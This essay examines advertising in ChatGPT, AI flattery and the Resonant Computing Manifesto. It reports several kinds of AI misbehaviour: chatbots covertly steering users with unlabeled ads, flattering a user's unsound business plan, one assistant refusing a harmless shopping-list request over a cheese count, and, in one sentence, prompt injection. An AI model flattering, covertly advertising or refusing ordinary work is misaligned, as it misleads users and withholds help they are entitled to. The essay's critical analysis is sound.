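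Hitzig's objection holds even if OpenAI has kept every promise so far, because the company can change its own promises. Google offers some evidence on the other side. It has sold labeled ads next to its search results for more than two decades without selling places in the unpaid results, so a company can live on advertising and still keep the two separate. But Google has also made its ads look more like ordinary results over the years, which is the kind of gradual change that worries Hitzig.

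### Why a visible ad does not show a biased answer

The announcement included a mock-up in which a user asks about Santa Fe, ChatGPT describes the city, and an ad for holiday cottages appears underneath. The ad shows that OpenAI sold the space, but not that the advertiser changed the description, because software can write the answer first and then pick an ad to match it. Even an answer that recommended the advertiser's cottages would be weak evidence of influence, since the cottages might deserve the recommendation.

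To find bias, researchers would have to compare answers with and without the advertiser's money. Suppose they ask ChatGPT for places to stay in Santa Fe 1,000 times before a hotel chain starts advertising and 1,000 times afterwards. If the chain appears in 20 percent of the first set and 21 percent of the second, the difference could easily be due to chance. A jump to 30 percent would be too large for chance, but the chain might have opened a popular new hotel. Researchers could check by asking the same questions on a paid plan without ads. If the figure rose to 30 percent there too, the new hotel would be the likelier explanation. If it stayed at 20 percent, advertising would be the leading explanation, provided that both plans ran the same model. The comparison would still miss a bias that OpenAI had trained into the model for everyone.

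No public evidence of this kind shows that advertisers have changed ChatGPT's answers. The second stage has therefore happened only in part. Sponsored content has arrived, and companies target it using people's conversations, but the documented steering is labeled and not subtle.

The mock-up comes closer to what Komoroske predicted in one feature, a button in the ad that opens a chat with the cottage company's own bot. Willison points out that the advertiser could presumably influence the bot's answers as much as it liked. Users who press the button have been told whose bot it is, but it looks and behaves much like the assistant they were just using. OpenAI also planned to test more conversational ads, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, a report on the first trials.

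### Whether people would notice

Brian Jay Tang, Kang Shin and other computer scientists at the University of Michigan tested the effects of putting ads inside a chatbot's answers. They built a chatbot that worked personalized product recommendations into its replies. In an experiment, 179 people used a version with no ads, unlabeled targeted ads, or labeled targeted ads. Participants struggled to detect the ads, and they rated the replies with unlabeled ads higher. Once the researchers told them about the advertising, participants found it manipulative and intrusive, and trusted the chatbot less.

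Tang and Shin report in AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) that ads in a chatbot's replies influenced people's product choices and that most participants did not recognize the manipulation. They consider ads inside replies "just a step away" from what OpenAI does now, but it is a large step because it would break OpenAI's promise to keep ads separate from answers. The experiment used the researchers' own chatbot, so it shows that hidden advertising can work but not whether any company uses it.

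The third stage has even less evidence behind it. Nobody has publicly shown that ChatGPT or Meta AI nudges users, without their noticing, toward behavior that benefits the company. Komoroske predicts nudges that people can't perceive, so the lack of complaints isn't evidence for or against his prediction. Evidence would have to come from inside a company, for example from an experiment that changed an assistant's replies and measured how much more people bought.

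The Michigan results suggest how a company could get there gradually. If people prefer replies when they don't notice the ads in them, and trust a chatbot less once they do, a company that tests different ad labels on its users will tend to find that fainter labels perform better. Federal Trade Commission rules require disclosure in the United States, which should stop a company from removing the label altogether. But AIhub still advises readers to look for the words "ad" or "sponsored" even where they are hard to see.

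## AI that flatters and AI that helps

An assistant without ads could still flatter people, so Komoroske needs to explain what good advice is as well as who pays for it. In the Techdirt essay, he says an assistant should tell people what they need to hear, even when they want to hear something else. He also distinguishes hollow technology, which people regret using, from resonant technology, which leaves them nourished, a distinction that covers much more than advice. In *What Got Lost in the Optimization*, he grants that the two "can look identical from outside" and offers two tests. The first is to look closer, because hollow things get less impressive with each layer and resonant things get more impressive. The second is to ask whether you would recommend the thing to someone you care about.

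Looking closer is a better test for flattery than asking whether people would recommend the chatbot to a friend. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, many people mistook flattering replies for fair ones, and anyone who makes that mistake would happily recommend the chatbot.

Komoroske also distinguishes AI that replaces thinking from AI that prompts more of it. In a line from his notes that Willison (2025) quoted that January, he says language models should help people do "more thinking" and asks whether the extra leverage will leave them satisfied with doing less. In *Bits and Bobs 5/26/25* (2025), he describes professors and judges who "farm out" their thinking to a junior and then reject anything that contradicts them, so they never learn that they are wrong. A flattering chatbot is worse than the junior because it may not contradict them at all.

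Komoroske blames competition for hollowness. The benefit of each optimization is immediate and easy to measure, while the harm is vague and comes later, so companies keep taking steps that they find "nearly impossible to reverse", though OpenAI did reverse its April 2025 update. He borrows a point from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, that an optimizing system will sacrifice anything it doesn't measure for a tiny gain in what it does measure. But Komoroske goes too far when he adds that whatever the target omits ends up at its worst possible value. Honesty suffers only where it conflicts with the target, which is most likely when the truth is unwelcome. Giving someone the right train time creates no such conflict.

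### One plan and two assistants

In a hypothetical case, a payroll clerk with $30,000 in savings wants to resign and sell houseplants by subscription at $35 a box. Forty friends and followers have said they would sign up. She tells an AI assistant all this and asks for help with her resignation letter.

The flattering assistant praises her courage, describes forty people as strong early demand and writes a gracious letter. It then offers to design a logo. She enjoys the conversation and returns to have the logo designed.

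The helpful assistant asks what each box costs to fill and ship. She works out that it costs $29, which leaves her $6 per box. Her living costs are $3,600 a month, so she would need 600 subscribers to cover them. Even if all forty of hers signed up, they would bring in only $240 a month, and her savings would last just under nine months. The assistant suggests that she sell some boxes in advance while she still has a salary. It also tells her that she would need only 240 subscribers if she found a supplier who brought the cost down to $20. If she still wants the letter after that, the assistant writes it.

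The flattering reply fails on a closer look because its praise would suit any plan, so she learns nothing from it about this one. She can check every figure in the helpful reply. An assistant that only told her not to resign would be frank and probably right, but it wouldn't help her judge her next idea.

An assistant that disagrees with its user isn't necessarily helpful. Komoroske recounts in *Bits and Bobs 11/24/25* (2025) that Claude once refused to put the ingredients for his "Five Cheese Mac and Cheese" on a shopping list because the recipe named only four cheeses.

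Some evidence suggests that people will accept unwelcome facts from a machine. Komoroske's notes of May 2025 describe a talk by Tom Costello, whose research found that language models could produce lasting changes in the views of people who believe conspiracy theories. The researchers varied eight features that might have made the model convincing, and only its command of facts mattered. However, models allowed to lie were about as good at persuading people to believe conspiracy theories. Komoroske concludes that this makes an assistant's loyalty even more important.

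### A private assistant

Komoroske calls the alternative intentional technology, meaning technology that serves the goals people would endorse on reflection. Its central element is what he calls a Private Intelligence, an assistant that works only for its user and has no conflict of interest. The design separates the user's context, the model and the interface, which a service like ChatGPT bundles together.

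Web browsers keep each site's data apart from every other site's, under what is called the same-origin paradigm. This stops one site from stealing another's data, but it also means that data piles up wherever it already is. Few people will move their calendar to a start-up's app when Google already has all their data. Komoroske told Every that chatbots have inherited this problem, and that one solution is to let many programs work on the same store of data, as desktop programs open the same files. Since running everything at home is inconvenient, he favors confidential computing, in which programs run in a sealed part of a cloud server that even the hosting company can't read. The model has to be sealed too, because if the assistant sends the clerk's finances to an outside model, her privacy depends on what that model's owner does with them.

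Komoroske wants models to be as interchangeable as electricity suppliers. He thinks no single model can be unbiased, so people need several and an easy way to switch. The clerk could give her figures to two models and compare the answers. That would help less with flattery than with political bias, because Cheng and colleagues found flattery across the eleven models they tested.

Komoroske departs furthest from today's products in his view of the interface. "Chat is a feature, not a paradigm", he wrote in his slides for the September 2025 talk. One reason is security, because attackers can hide instructions in an email or web page that a chatbot reads, a trick called prompt injection. He argues that something so easily confused shouldn't be in charge. He also thinks AI "should just be plumbing", with no personality whose motives people have to question. That would remove many occasions for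 flattery. One of his examples is a shopping list that sorts itself by the aisles of the local store, without commenting on its user. The clerk could use a small calculator that shows how many subscribers she needs at each price. But it can't show her whether the risk is worth taking, and she will probably want to talk that over with a person or an AI.

### The Resonant Computing Manifesto

Komoroske and 13 others turned these ideas into a manifesto during 2025. In the Techdirt article *Bring Back Innovation That Empowers, Rather Than Extracts*, Mike Masnick, who runs the site and belonged to the group, credits Komoroske with organizing it. The group met regularly and considered around 100 names. The name they chose draws on the architect Christopher Alexander, who spent his career asking why some buildings deaden people and others make them feel more human. They argue that software once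 had to be designed for the average user to reach millions of people, but that AI can now adapt it to each person.

Komoroske sent a version to his mailing list on 22 October, and the group launched the final text, which has five principles, in early December at a WIRED event in San Francisco. Flattery appears nowhere in the text, so the right-hand column is an inference from each principle, not the drafters' view.

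| Principle | What it asks for | Likely effect on flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Private | People are the primary stewards of their own context | Gives a provider less material for tailoring flattery, though a model can flatter without it |
| Dedicated | Software works exclusively for its user, with no hidden agenda | Removes a provider's motive to flatter, but not the user's taste for it |
| Plural | No single entity controls digital spaces, and people have a real choice | Lets people leave a flattering assistant if a franker one exists |
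| Adaptable | Software is open-ended and fits each person's needs | Could go either way, since some people will adapt it to praise them |
| Prosocial | Technology helps people connect and be better neighbors | Counts against an assistant that makes people less willing to mend a quarrel |

The "Dedicated" principle came closer to ruling out flattery in its October version than in its final one. The October version asked for software that "holds your best interest as its highest priority", and it is rarely in someone's best interest to hear that a bad plan is good. The final version asks for software that works "exclusively for you". An assistant could meet that standard and still praise the clerk's plan, as long as nobody else was paying for the praise.

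Hundreds of people signed, including the publisher Tim O'Reilly and the security expert Bruce Schneier. Komoroske announced a first event in New York in March 2026 and an evening of demonstrations in San Francisco on 13 May.

Common Tools is building software along these lines. Komoroske chose the company's name because every tool someone makes on its platform is supposed to go into a commons for everyone to use. This requires a safe way for people to run a stranger's program on their private data. The company's approach is to control where data can go, so users don't have to trust whoever wrote the code. For example, a program could read a shopping list but couldn't send it anywhere.

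The company does some of its work in a public code repository. skills.sh's *pattern-critic* (2026) is a directory entry for one of the repository's add-ons for coding agents. It dates from January 2026 and showed 54 installations, so the developer following was small. In *Bits and Bobs 5/18/26* (2026), Komoroske was still asking whether people who write software for themselves will supply enough software for everyone else, or whether creators will need to earn something from it. He also wrote that a product has to appeal to people who don't care about its vision. That is a sensible rule, but it means a private assistant has to win over the same kind of users as ChatGPT, and flattery helps a product do that.

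### Is the manifesto too vague to test?

Days after the launch, Wesley Aptekar-Cassels went through the manifesto line by line in *The “Resonant Computing Manifesto” is not very good* (2025). He asked what "context" means, how controlling it gives anyone power, and which properties would make a system prosocial. He dismissed the list of theses published alongside the manifesto as "TED talk aphorisms". In *On the resonant computing manifesto* (2025), another blogger found the text lifeless and told the drafters to build good software instead.

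Masnick concedes that "manifestos are cheap" and describes this one as a starting point. Replying to readers' comments, he said it was meant to help the engineers and product managers who do the work push back against their bosses. Komoroske says people signed because the text described something they had each felt separately, and that its value lay in showing them they weren't alone. These are good reasons to publish a manifesto, but they don't make it any easier to test. Komoroske had written earlier, in a general note on metrics, that every measure is a proxy and that people who optimize for it will exploit the gap between the measure and what it stands for. He could say the same of any score for resonance, but without a measure, any company can call its product resonant.

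A better reply, though not one they make, is that parts of the manifesto can be tested without defining resonance. Researchers could time how long it takes to switch assistants without losing anything. They could test for flattery by giving an assistant two versions of the clerk's plan, one that earns $6 a box and one that earns $20, and checking whether its enthusiasm changes.

Aptekar-Cassels's sharper objection is to the word "exclusively". Companies build safeguards into their models so that they refuse some requests, and a model that refuses its user is not working exclusively for that user. He thinks the drafters must either want the safeguards removed or not have thought it through. One could reply, though again the drafters don't, that a lawyer can be loyal to a client and still refuse to forge a document. But Komoroske may not want that defense. In May 2025 he praised the droids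 in the television series *Andor*, which complain about breaking the law but help their owners do it anyway. He took this as the sign that they are truly on their owners' side.

### Who gains from the alternative?

Komoroske runs a company that would profit if people came to distrust the big chatbots. Aptekar-Cassels ended his post by hoping that the manifesto would help its drafters get funding. The blog *gameboat* counted three venture capitalists among the drafters, said that such investors don't give money away, and predicted that the "decentralized" apps would enrich the same part of Silicon Valley.

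A financial interest is a reason to check an argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong, and OpenAI has an interest in the opposite conclusion. Komoroske can also point out that Common Tools is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. His main safeguard is charging users. He told Every that if people don't pay for the computing they use, the system probably isn't serving their interests, and that they could pay by subscription or by usage.

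Usage fees could bring back the incentive to keep people talking. A company that earns a margin on every hour of computing makes more money when people use more of it, which isn't true under a flat subscription. It could avoid this incentive by charging only what the computing costs and earning its profit elsewhere. Komoroske acknowledged the broader danger in *Bits and Bobs 5/26/26* (2026), where he wrote that the tension between work someone is proud of and quick money grows with success. Common Tools has not yet faced that tension at the scale of OpenAI or Google.

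### Who decides what people need to hear?

If an assistant tells people what they need to hear, someone has to decide what they need. If the company decides, the assistant becomes paternalistic instead of flattering. Komoroske rejects that outcome, arguing that nobody could be the sole judge of truth for everyone, and that even a well-meaning dictator would fail because people's interests differ. His standard is the person's own second-order desires, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for what someone wants to want. He likes the idea of "Type 2" recommender systems, which would base their suggestions on those desires.

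This leaves the decision to the right person, but an assistant still has to find out what that person wants to want, and it could guess wrong or use the guess as an excuse to overrule them. The clerk's case suggests a partial answer, which goes beyond anything Komoroske has proposed. Without knowing her deeper wishes, the assistant can show her, unasked, the arithmetic that says she needs 600 subscribers, and leave the choice about risk to her. This works less well for a quarrel with a partner, where there is no arithmetic and the assistant has heard only one side.

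### Would a loyal assistant still flatter?

The strongest objection to the remedy holds even if every part of it works. The clerk owns her data, pays for her own computing and has an assistant that no advertiser can reach. But she likes praise, so if the assistant learns from her reactions, it will learn to praise her while remaining loyal to her.

Komoroske partly accepts this, since he expects most people to prefer the feeling of growth to actual growth. He has shown interest in research on assistance games, in which a system infers a person's goals from their behavior instead of pursuing a fixed target. This approach alone would not solve the problem, because someone who keeps returning for compliments appears to have compliments as a goal.

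A more promising approach, though Komoroske has not proposed it either, is to let people decide in advance. On a calm day the clerk could tell her assistant to show her the costs before it helps with any large financial decision, much as people set up automatic savings because they know they will be tempted to spend. She could cancel the instruction when she wanted praise, but not without noticing that she was doing so. A company that makes its money from engagement has little reason to offer such a setting or to make it hard to switch off, whereas a company with no stake in the outcome could do both.

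Even then, the underlying model would probably come from one of the large laboratories and keep its trained habits. Privacy would also make those habits harder to study in ordinary use. Anthropic measured Claude's flattery by running a classifier over people's conversations. If Komoroske's sealed servers work as he intends, no company could do that without its users' permission, and researchers would have to rely on volunteers and test prompts.
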